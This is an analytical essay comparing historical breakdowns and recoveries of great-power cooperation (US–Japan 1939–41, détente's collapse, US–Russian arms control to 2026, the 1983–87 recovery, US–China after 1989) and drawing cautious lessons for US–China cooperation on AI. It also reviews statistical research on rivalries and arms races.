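The political scientist Dale Copeland gives Japan more space than any other case in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Liberal scholars usually argue that trade discourages war because war would destroy its benefits. Realists answer that trade makes countries dependent, and that dependent countries may fight to secure what they need. Copeland thinks either can be right. The central claim in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (Snyder 2015) is that the effect of trade depends on how much governments expect to trade in future and whether they think dependence will benefit them or make them vulnerable.

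Copeland gives the example of a country with an output of 100, which would rise to 110 if it traded with a rival. Its companies would specialise, so a later cut-off would leave it with only 85. The country depends on its rival for the difference of 25. To extend the example, suppose its leaders think a war would leave them with the equivalent of 95. If they see a 90% chance that trade will continue, peace is worth 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 85 = 107.5, and they have no reason to fight. If they see only a 20% chance, peace is worth 90 and war looks better. The country's output today is 110 in both cases, so figures for current trade would not reveal the danger.

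Expectations can also worsen by themselves. A government that doubts its supplier tries to depend on it less, perhaps by seizing or securing other sources. The supplier sees this as a threat and restricts trade further. Copeland calls this a "trade-security spiral".

*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) contains three reviews of Copeland's book and his reply. One reviewer, Patrick Shea, objected that a country could return to an output of 100 by making more for itself. Copeland answered that its rivals might have grown to 120 or 130 by then, and that Japan's leaders feared this kind of relative decline. Shea also asked why Japan waited until the oil stopped if merely expecting to lose trade leads to war. Copeland replied that great powers try diplomacy first, and that Tokyo moved definitively towards war only in late November, when it was clear that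 Roosevelt would not relent.

Copeland's account of Roosevelt's motives is more controversial. Copeland accepts that Japan would probably have attacked the Soviet Union if oil shipments had resumed, and argues that Roosevelt kept the sanctions knowing they would draw Japan south, which would let the Soviet army concentrate on Germany. On this view, Washington understood and accepted the risk of war. Richard Maass, another reviewer, doubts that fear of decline explains Japan's conduct, because its leaders had wanted to dominate Manchuria for half a century.

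The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Copeland examined 40 crises and wars and found support for the theory in 86.7% of them. Benjamin Fordham pointed out that the list leaves out great powers that had little conflict, such as the United States and Britain after 1896. If governments that worry about their trade usually stay at peace, a list of crises and wars will not show it. Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, adds that countries may trade less because they are likely to fight. Bad relations could then cause both the gloomy expectations and the war. Gartzke also thinks Copeland's book says too little about how leaders form their expectations, which the whole argument depends on.

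These criticisms make it hard to accept that trade expectations explain most great-power wars. They do much less to weaken the narrower claim, useful to observers, that a measure can change what a country expects long before it changes what the country can buy, as the treaty notice of 1939 did. China's guidance that state-funded data centres should use Chinese chips likewise suggests that Beijing expects little from American suppliers, even when Washington is granting licences.

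### The end of détente, 1974–1980

Détente was the relaxation of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union in the early 1970s. In 1972 the two governments limited their nuclear missiles in the SALT I agreements and also signed agreements on science, space and trade.

Trade was the first part of détente to fail. At the end of 1974, Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment and capped government-backed credits to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years. In January 1975, Moscow refused to put the 1972 trade agreement into effect.

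An observer in 1975 still had good reasons for optimism about US–Soviet relations. American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in July, and in August both governments signed the Helsinki accords on security and human rights in Europe. In October the Soviet Union agreed to buy at least 6 million tonnes of American grain a year for five years.

Africa then became the main source of tension. Cuban troops with Soviet weapons helped one side take power in Angola's civil war, and in March 1976 President Gerald Ford stopped using the word "détente". In 1977 and 1978 the Soviet Union and Cuba intervened again, to help Ethiopia fight Somalia over the Ogaden region. The United States suspended talks about limiting naval forces in the Indian Ocean. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, later said that the SALT arms talks lay "buried in the sands of the Ogaden".

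The Soviet Union also began deploying the SS-20, a new missile that could hit Western Europe, and NATO responded in December 1979 by deciding to base new American missiles there. After Soviet courts tried several dissidents in July 1978, Carter blocked the sale of a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS and required licences to export oil-drilling equipment.

The arms talks survived all of this. On 18 June 1979 Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which would have limited each side to 2,250 long-range missile launchers and bombers. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and a dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba delayed it that autumn. In December the Senate Armed Services Committee voted ten to none, with seven abstentions, to adopt a report against the treaty. Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan a few days later.

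On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. The next day he stopped the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain, allowing only the 8 million tonnes that the 1975 agreement guaranteed. He also cut back technology sales and official exchanges. In late January the Soviet authorities exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov to the city of Gorky. The US National Academy of Sciences then suspended joint seminars with its Soviet counterpart for six months, although individual scientists could still visit.

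The grain embargo and the suspended seminars got much more attention than the trade law of 1975, but an observer could learn very little from them because it was already clear by January 1980 that relations were terrible. The embargo was also easy to undo. American farmers hated it, the Soviet Union bought much of the grain elsewhere, and President Ronald Reagan ended it in April 1981. The Senate never approved SALT II, though both sides broadly kept to its limits until 1986. Washington let the agreements on science and space lapse in 1982.

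It is hard to prove that the trade law helped cause what followed. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated much of détente, thought Congress had taken away one of Moscow's main reasons for restraint, and Copeland's theory would predict the same. But Moscow had other reasons to intervene in Angola, where a friendly movement was close to power and Congress would not pay for an American response. The trade law was a good early sign that support for détente was weak in Washington, whether or not it changed any decision in Moscow.

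### US–Russian arms control, 2014–2026

In 2014 two treaties still limited American and Russian nuclear missiles. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, as the Kyiv Independent reports. It also let each side inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year.

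In July 2014, four months after Russia annexed Crimea, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. American officials had already raised the matter privately, so the date partly reflects a decision to go public. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. The two governments argued for four years before President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

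The United States also left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, in November 2020, and Russia followed a year later. New START inspections had stopped in March 2020, but only because of the pandemic, and the treaty was otherwise working. Both countries had met its limits on time in 2018, and in February 2021 they extended it for five years, the maximum it allowed, according to Russia Matters' *Is There Life After New START?* (2026). That summer Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin opened a new dialogue on nuclear stability. Their officials met in January 2022, six weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

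Washington suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspectors return, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty while promising to respect its limits. *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026) describes this as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. Both governments then stopped exchanging data about their forces.

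The lack of inspections gradually weakened trust in the treaty's limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the finding in an American compliance report for 2024 that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of the year. Washington might have settled the question if it had had inspectors at Russian bases. Instead, the small doubt became another argument against renewing the treaty.

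In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump first told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but later called the treaty badly negotiated and said Russia was grossly violating it. In *New START on the Brink*, Liang and Kimball (2026) saw no prospect of talks on a successor. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Alexander Yermakov, a Russian analyst, noted that the two sides had not fully implemented it for quite some time.

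The day after New START expired, a senior American official argued in Geneva that a treaty with "only one nuclear power" no longer suited a world with several, RFE/RL reported. The United States proposed talks among several nuclear powers instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cites reports that the United States and Russia had agreed to keep discussing a follow-on agreement. Talks would be welcome, but they would not replace the information about the other side's forces or the standing commission where officials could raise problems, both of which NTI lists among the losses from the treaty's expiry.

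Parts of this breakdown already count as lasting under the five-year test. The INF Treaty ended more than seven years ago, and American and Russian inspectors have not visited each other's bases under New START since March 2020. The loss of New START's limits is too recent to qualify.

### The three cases compared

| | US–Japan, 1939–1941 | Détente, 1974–1980 | US–Russian arms control, 2014–2026 |
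|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Strong protests over China, but a mild treaty notice | Ford drops the word "détente" in 1976 | Public accusation of a treaty violation in 2014 |
| Talks | Continued until the attack | Produced SALT II six months before the invasion of Afghanistan | Met six weeks before the invasion of Ukraine |
| Trade limits | Licences in 1940; freeze and oil cut-off in 1941 | Tariffs and credits in 1975; technology in 1978; grain in 1980 | Sanctions from 2014, mostly separate from arms control |
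| Legal lock-in | Commercial treaty ended in January 1940 | Jackson–Vanik; SALT II never ratified | INF Treaty ended in 2019; New START expired in 2026 |
| Verification | None | Mainly satellites, which kept working | Inspections stopped in 2020; data exchange in 2023 |
| Triggering crisis | Japan's move into southern Indochina | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Russian invasion of Ukraine |

In all three cases, an agreement ended or stalled and the governments did not replace it. Washington and Tokyo had no commercial treaty after January 1940. SALT II was meant to replace part of SALT I but never came into force. Nobody negotiated a new ban on medium-range missiles after 2019, and New START expired without a successor. A government can end an agreement because it wants a better one, so the ending alone is ambiguous, and months without a serious proposal for a replacement are a worse sign.

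Talks also continued until shortly before each breakdown. They were real negotiations, and one produced a signed treaty, but they gave almost no warning. The three leaders' meetings of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of where the rivalry is heading, though an absence of talks would be a bad sign.

The earliest signs differed from case to case. Against Japan, Washington began in 1938 with informal requests to American companies. Its first legal step, the notice ending the commercial treaty, came a year later, more than two years before the war. Against the Soviet Union, the first sign was a law, Jackson–Vanik, which Congress passed five years before the grain embargo. In the arms control case, it was an accusation, made five years before the INF Treaty ended. The tone of official statements was a poor guide to their consequences. Hull's notice to Japan was politely worded but had serious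 consequences. Ford stopped using the word "détente" in the middle of an election campaign, and the arms talks continued.

Several of the best-remembered measures came after a breakdown had already begun. The grain embargo, the suspended seminars and Russia's refusal of inspections each followed an invasion. A measure can also follow one crisis and help cause the next. The oil cut-off was a response to Japan's move into Indochina, but it also gave Japan's leaders a deadline, because their stocks would last at most two years in peacetime and less in war.

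A military move into a third country triggered each breakdown. For the United States and China, the obvious equivalent would be a Chinese attack on Taiwan or a blockade of the island. Either would probably end cooperation on AI within days, even if talks on AI had been going well.

### What three cases can't settle

Fordham's criticism of Copeland also applies to these three cases, because all of them ended in breakdown. They suggest that agreements often lapse before a breakdown, but they do not show how often agreements lapse in rivalries without one. If agreements lapse almost as often in those rivalries, a lapse is only weak evidence that a breakdown is coming.

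Hindsight also makes the sequences look tidier than they were. In 1975 the Apollo–Soyuz docking and the grain agreement seemed at least as important as the Jackson–Vanik dispute over tariffs. If the Senate had later approved SALT II, historians would probably treat Jackson–Vanik as a minor irritation. In 2021 the extension of New START looked like a recovery, and some who welcomed it had good arguments.

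The invasions may explain more than any earlier signal. The United States would not have imposed the grain embargo if the Soviet Union had not invaded Afghanistan, though the committee report suggests that SALT II was already in trouble. Washington would have had little reason to restrict trade with Japan without the war in China. The INF Treaty is the best evidence that cooperation can fail without a new invasion, since it ended more than two years before Russia's full-scale attack on Ukraine, but the fighting that began there in 2014 had already damaged relations.

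The cases are not fully independent either. Two involve Washington and Moscow, and all three involve the United States, whose archives and newspapers are unusually open. That makes American measures easier to list than the other side's decisions.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The United States and China have no AI treaty or AI inspections, so observers of their AI rivalry lack the clearest warnings from the arms control case: an accusation that the other side has broken an agreed rule, six months' formal notice of withdrawal, or a date after which inspections stop. A breakdown over AI might only mean that something never starts, such as an incident channel, and neither government would have to announce that. The November session of the AI dialogue did not take place, and officials hardly commented on it.

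This would also be hard to call a durable breakdown, because a dialogue with one reported exchange is barely working cooperation. The two countries have more to lose in trade, scientific contact and the military talks, all of which predate any proposal for an AI dialogue.

Trade in chips most resembles the Japanese case, but chips are not used up the way oil is. Japan's leaders could count the months until their navy ran out of fuel. A chip in a Chinese data centre keeps working for years after sales end, and Chinese factories can make some replacements. China can also withhold minerals that American industry needs, while Japan had no comparable hold over the United States. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes war a far worse way to escape dependence.

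China's position would be closer to Japan's in 1941 if leaders in Beijing decided that a few years with too few chips would leave China permanently behind. They would then face a deadline even though their existing chips still worked. Some Chinese military writers already fear falling behind permanently, but the government's plans mostly treat AI as something to spread through the economy over many years. That leaves much more time to adapt to a chip cut-off than Japan had to adapt to its own.

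## Setbacks from which cooperation recovered

Some rivalries have shown many of the same warning signs and then improved. At the end of 1983, relations between Washington and Moscow were probably at their worst in two decades, and they had no date for resuming missile talks. Four years later they signed a treaty to destroy an entire class of missiles. US–China relations recovered only in part after June 1989. Trade grew more than sixfold by 2000, but American limits on selling weapons and police equipment to China are still in force.

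### The autumn of 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet officials took five days to admit it. President Reagan called the attack a "crime against humanity", and Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, said recent events had ended any illusion that American policy might improve. The American government's actions were much milder than its language. American negotiators returned to the missile talks in Geneva within a week, and Reagan kept the grain agreement his government had signed a few days before the attack.

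In November 1983 NATO staff rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in a command exercise called Able Archer 83. The CIA's *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots* confirms that Soviet air forces in Central Europe went on unusually high alert in response. It is much less clear how frightened Soviet leaders were. A presidential advisory board later concluded that Washington might have put relations "on a hair trigger", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. War on the Rocks published a rebuttal of such claims in 2021. An official American history, which the National Security Archive reproduces, accepts that the Soviet military reacted differently than it had to earlier exercises. But it suggests that later accounts confuse the exercise with Moscow's public talk of war over new American missiles. Outsiders did not know about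 the alert at the time, so they could not have used it as a signal.

On 22 November the West German parliament voted to accept the American missiles that NATO had planned in answer to the SS-20. The following day, the Soviet delegation ended the talks on medium-range missiles at what Time's *A Soviet Walkout* called the shortest meeting of the negotiations. Talks on long-range missiles stopped soon afterwards. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, the American negotiator Edward Rowny recalls going home in December without a date for returning.

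American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* attributes the Soviet walkout to paralysis in an ageing leadership, though an observer might easily have taken it for a settled decision to give up on arms control. Soviet leaders had threatened to leave if West Germany accepted the missiles, and they would have lost credibility by staying. Fearon called this kind of commitment tied hands. Carrying out such a public threat is weak evidence of what a government wants next.

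### Why the talks resumed, and why they succeeded

The talks resumed on 12 March 1985, according to a CIA chronology, after a gap of more than 15 months. Moscow had said it would not return while the new missiles stayed in Europe, but they were still there when it did. In January George Shultz, the American secretary of state, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had agreed on a wider agenda that included space weapons, which Rowny says the Soviets insisted on. This let Moscow present the talks as new and avoid admitting that it had dropped its condition.

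Shultz and Gromyko agreed on the return to Geneva two months before the talks opened, when the ailing Konstantin Chernenko led the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev became leader only the day before the talks began. Reagan had already softened his approach, with a speech in January 1984 calling for dialogue and a White House meeting with Gromyko that September.

Gorbachev had much more to do with the treaty itself. The first round of talks, from 1981 to 1983, had produced no agreement. ADST, an association that records American diplomats' memories, describes the two positions in *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016). Reagan proposed that neither side have any medium-range missiles, while Moscow wanted to block the American ones and keep its own. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) shows that the Soviet Union later made most of the concessions. In February 1987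 Gorbachev dropped his demand that a deal on medium-range missiles be tied to agreements on long-range missiles and missile defence. He then agreed to give up the SS-23, a missile the Soviet military had only just deployed.

The two leaders signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. Under it the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The public signs in between were mixed. Less than two weeks after the talks resumed, a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. In August 1986 Moscow arrested an American journalist, and in October a summit in Reykjavik ended without agreement. Later that month Washington expelled 55 Soviet diplomats, and Moscow withdrew all 260 Soviet employees from the American embassy. An observer counting hostile acts would have become more pessimistic four months before Gorbachev's most important concession.

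Economic strain, the usual alternative explanation, probably gave a new Soviet leader a strong reason to want calmer relations without determining what he would offer for them. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, the military took a very large share of output, and oil prices roughly halved in 1986. But most of this strain already existed in 1983, when Moscow walked out of the talks, and oil prices fell after the talks had resumed. The treaty also saved little money, since the Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles it destroyed.

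American diplomats tend to emphasize the role of pressure. ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016) credits NATO's unity and Gorbachev's conclusion that having no missiles on either side was better than facing the American ones. If so, the 1983 deployment, which looked like hardening, helped produce the 1987 treaty. However, people who carried out a policy have reason to think it worked, and the deployment first led the Soviets to walk out of the talks. Brookings (2016) finds that a treaty that had not been possible between 1981 and 1983 became possible between 1985 and 1987. The best explanation combines American pressure, which made the old Soviet position unattractive, with a Soviet leader willing to abandon it.

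The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended détente, but the US president signed a major agreement with the Soviet leader while Soviet troops were still fighting there.

### The hotline and other direct links

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders could take half a day to arrive and be translated. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It used teleprinters because written messages leave less room for misunderstanding than a telephone call through interpreters.

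Leaders first relied on the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship, not to join the war. The message explained the flights to Soviet commanders, who could see the aircraft but not tell their purpose. The hotline had carried no crisis messages for almost four years before that, but operators had kept it ready by exchanging test messages every hour. Likewise, regular tests of the planned AI incident channel would be better evidence that it works than the number of warnings it carries.

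Neither government is known to have used the hotline over the airliner or Able Archer. But in July 1984, during the walkout, they agreed to upgrade it with equipment that could send maps and documents. American and Soviet naval officers also kept meeting annually to discuss dangerous encounters at sea. Such cooperation was useful to both sides even if they expected relations to stay bad, so it was only weak evidence that a recovery was coming.

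The airliner disaster led the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan to agree in 1985 on a new link between air traffic controllers in Anchorage, Khabarovsk and Tokyo, so that they could warn one another about an aircraft off course. The three governments did not need to agree on who was to blame for the shooting.

A communication channel also works only if both sides are willing to use it. The United States and China agreed in 1998 to set up a direct line between their presidents, but after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton by telephone for a week.

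### What the scientists contributed

The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. In 1962, Soviet and American participants proposed sealed, automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered to accept three of them that December. But the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow alongside the stations, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

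Scientists had more success in the 1980s. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made a private agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences under which American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Soviet officials had long treated inspection as a cover for spying, so their permission was a credible sign that they were willing to accept some outside monitoring. It came more than a year before the INF Treaty allowed inspectors into missile bases.

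Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had allowed back from exile in December 1986, told a Moscow forum in February 1987 that missile cuts should not depend on American limits on missile defence. Two weeks later, Gorbachev separated medium-range missiles from the arms-control package. The timing suggests that Sakharov may have influenced him, but Gorbachev's advisers were recommending the same step that month. Experts also agreed on human control of nuclear weapons before Biden and Xi did, but the order of events doesn't prove influence in either case.

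The scientists probably affected how Soviet leaders thought about missile defence. Several of Gorbachev's scientific advisers had spent years discussing it with Americans, and they argued that the Soviet Union could counter an American shield for much less than the shield would cost to build. That made it easier for Gorbachev to sign a treaty while Reagan's missile defence programme continued. The conversations could matter only because Gorbachev, who wanted to hear that conclusion, had come to power.

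### The United States and China after June 1989

On 5 June 1989, the day after Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, President George H. W. Bush suspended military visits and arms sales to China. He later suspended high-level meetings too, but within a month he had secretly sent two senior officials to Beijing. In February 1990 Congress wrote several of the restrictions into law.

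| Field | After June 1989 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | American exports fell about 16% in 1990, but total trade grew | Permanent normal trade status from 2002 |
| Presidents' meetings | None | Clinton and Jiang met in November 1993 |
| Military contacts | Suspended | Resumed in late 1993, with later interruptions |
| Civil nuclear exports | Blocked by law | Allowed from 1998 |
| Arms and police equipment | Banned | Still banned |

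Importers, retailers and exporters had much to lose if China's normal trade status ended, and they lobbied every year for its renewal. In 1992 Congress twice voted to attach human rights conditions, and Bush vetoed both bills. Clinton imposed conditions in 1993, then dropped them a year later, although China had not met them in full.

Arms sales had much weaker support. Washington had sold weapons to China in the 1980s mainly to strengthen it against the Soviet Union, and that reason disappeared in 1991. A president could lift the ban without a new law by telling Congress that doing so was in the national interest, but none has wanted to defend selling weapons or police equipment to Beijing.

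By the five-year test, arms cooperation broke down durably. Military contacts resumed after about four and a half years, just inside the limit, and trade never really broke down. A single judgment of the whole relationship would have missed most of these differences. Advanced chips resemble both trade and arms cooperation, since companies want to sell them, as they wanted to trade in the 1990s, but the chips also have military uses. AI safety talks have no comparable commercial lobby, although they would take very little effort to restore.

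### How long rivalries last

In *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, Diehl and Goertz count 1,166 rivalries between states since 1816. They call 63 of these, about 5%, "enduring", meaning that the two states had at least six militarised disputes over at least 20 years. A dispute is militarised if a state threatens, displays or uses force. Most rivalries therefore end fairly early, but the 63 include the most dangerous ones, such as those between the United States and the Soviet Union and between India and Pakistan.

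These totals depend heavily on definitions. *The New Rivalry Dataset* (Klein, Goertz and Diehl, 2006) extended the data from 1992 to 2001 and added criteria beyond the frequency of disputes. It counted 115 enduring rivalries, an increase that could hardly be due to the nine extra years alone. Six databases of rivalries have only 23 cases in common, though the largest contains 290. A rivalry must also last at least 20 years to count as enduring, so the definition partly determines its length. Researchers usually wait at least ten years after the last dispute before recording that a rivalry has ended, so this method cannot identify a recovery as it happens.

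Diehl and Goertz explain the pattern with punctuated equilibrium, an idea from evolutionary biology. A rivalry settles at a level of hostility and stays there until a shock, such as a world war or a revolution, disturbs it. The end of the US–Soviet rivalry fits reasonably well. But shocks are common, so it is easy to find one in the decade before any rivalry ended. If, hypothetically, a shock occurred in 80% of all decades, finding one before 90% of endings would only weakly support the theory.

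*Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* uses data on 63 enduring rivalries to test shocks against other explanations for why they end. Its hazard model estimates how conditions in a given year change the chance that a rivalry will end. The results emphasize domestic politics and how much the disputed issues matter to each side. Both findings fit the Soviet case, where a new leader made most of the concessions, but they are discouraging about Taiwan, which matters enormously to Beijing.

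Even a real improvement in conditions may take a long time to end a rivalry. For example, a rivalry with a 3% chance of ending each year has an 86% chance of lasting another five years (0.97⁵). If better conditions double the annual chance to 6%, it still has a 73% chance of lasting that long.

*Making Up Is Hard To Do* (2023) proposes that former enemies reconcile faster after a war if they are more democratic, trade more and have larger markets. The United States and China have the trade and the markets but not shared democracy. The United States and the Soviet Union had little trade and no shared democracy in 1985, so serious cooperation did not require either, although those two countries were not recovering from a war with each other.

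### Do arms races lead to war?

The most quoted statistic on this subject comes from *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace 1979). Of 28 serious disputes between countries that had been building up their forces against each other, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of 71 disputes without an arms race. Wallace called arms races an important early warning and drew lessons for the debate over the SALT II treaty.

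Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to reproduce the result for disputes among major powers from 1816 to 1970 and found a much weaker link between build-ups and war. Of the 12 disputes that followed a build-up by both sides, 3 became wars, compared with 10 of the other 74.

Part of the difference comes from how the two studies counted large wars. Wallace split each war into pairs of opposing countries, so a war of three countries against four could enter the data 12 times. Miller (2025), who reviews the debate, notes that most of Wallace's support came from the two world wars.

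Both studies contain 73 disputes that did not become wars, but Wallace has 26 wars and Diehl has 13. If the 73 peaceful cases are the same and Diehl's merging of pairs removed 13 wars that had all followed arms races, Wallace's figure would fall from 23 of 28 (82%) to 10 of 15 (67%). Merging pairs could not have reduced it further, so the rest of the fall, to 25%, must come from the way each study defined an arms race.

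Wallace multiplied the two countries' rates of growth in military spending. Growth of 20% and 3% gives 60, and so does growth of 8% and 7.5%, although only the second pair looks much like an arms race. Diehl instead required growth on both sides to pass a threshold. Morrow (1989), quoted in Monotonous Menagerie's *Literature Review* (2011), describes a third analysis, by Mike Horn, which also counted each large dispute as one but measured build-ups differently. Horn found that up to 9 of 15 disputes after a six-year arms race became wars, as did up to 6 of 13 after a 12-year race. The share of disputes after an arms race that became wars therefore ranged from 25% to 60% under reasonable definitions, with much the same disputes.

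Diehl's 12 cases are too few to show that there is no link, though his result is often read that way. A difference as large as that between 25% and 14% would appear by chance about 30% of the time, so Diehl could easily have missed a moderate effect. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) tested several measures on several sets of disputes and found a positive, statistically significant link each time. Miller also found a link in newer data on rival states, but warned that the measure of build-ups is still unfinished.

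| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one | Effect of an arms race on the odds of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | × 13 |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) | × 1.9 |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | × 2.6 |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | × 2.8 |

The last column shows how much learning of an arms race should change an observer's estimate of the chance that a dispute will become a war. An arms race is a very strong signal of war on Wallace's figures but a modest one on later figures, in which about three-quarters of the disputes that followed arms races did not become wars.

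These figures do not show that arms races cause wars. Miller points out that governments do not start arms races when relations are going well, so hostility could explain both the arms races and the wars. Morrow adds that Wallace started from serious disputes, so he would miss any arms race that never led to one. The studies also count military spending, which is a poor measure of competition over AI because private companies pay for most of the chips and data centres.

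### What separated the recoveries from the breakdowns

The warning signs did not reliably distinguish setbacks that were followed by recovery from those that were not. US–Soviet arms talks stopped in 1983, but relations later recovered, while US–Japanese talks continued in 1941 before the two countries went to war. Harsh language and new weapons appeared in both kinds of setback.

The difference in leaders' aims mattered more. By 1987 both Reagan and Gorbachev wanted a treaty and could win support for one at home. In 1941 Japan's leaders would not give up what they had fought for in China, and Washington insisted that they do so. After 2022 Moscow was unwilling to treat arms control separately from American aid to Ukraine, although the two governments had negotiated about missiles in the 1980s despite the war in Afghanistan. Observers usually learn such aims late, from concessions that require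 a leader to make a real sacrifice.

It also helped when both sides could resume cooperation without embarrassment. The wider agenda of 1985 allowed Moscow to do this, and Bush's secret envoys did something similar in 1989 by keeping contact with Beijing while official meetings were suspended. When US–China military talks resumed after 2022, they likewise relied on formats that both sides already knew.

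Surviving channels probably sped up these recoveries without causing them. The hotline, the embassies and Pugwash all existed between 1980 and 1984, while relations worsened. Once both leaders wanted a treaty, their negotiators could start from Reagan's 1981 proposal and years of argument about which missiles to count. They finished 33 months after Gorbachev took office, even though they had to design the most intrusive inspections the two countries had ever accepted.

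Relations between the United States and China before 1972 are a useful check on this conclusion. Neither government had an embassy in the other's capital, but their ambassadors in Europe met more than 130 times between 1955 and 1970 and achieved very little. When Richard Nixon and Mao Zedong decided that they needed each other against the Soviet Union, they let those meetings lapse and sent messages through Pakistan instead. Nixon was in Beijing by February 1972. The lack of a working channel did not stop two leaders with a strong common interest, but they had many months to arrange the visit, which they would not have had in a crisis, when a working channel matters most.
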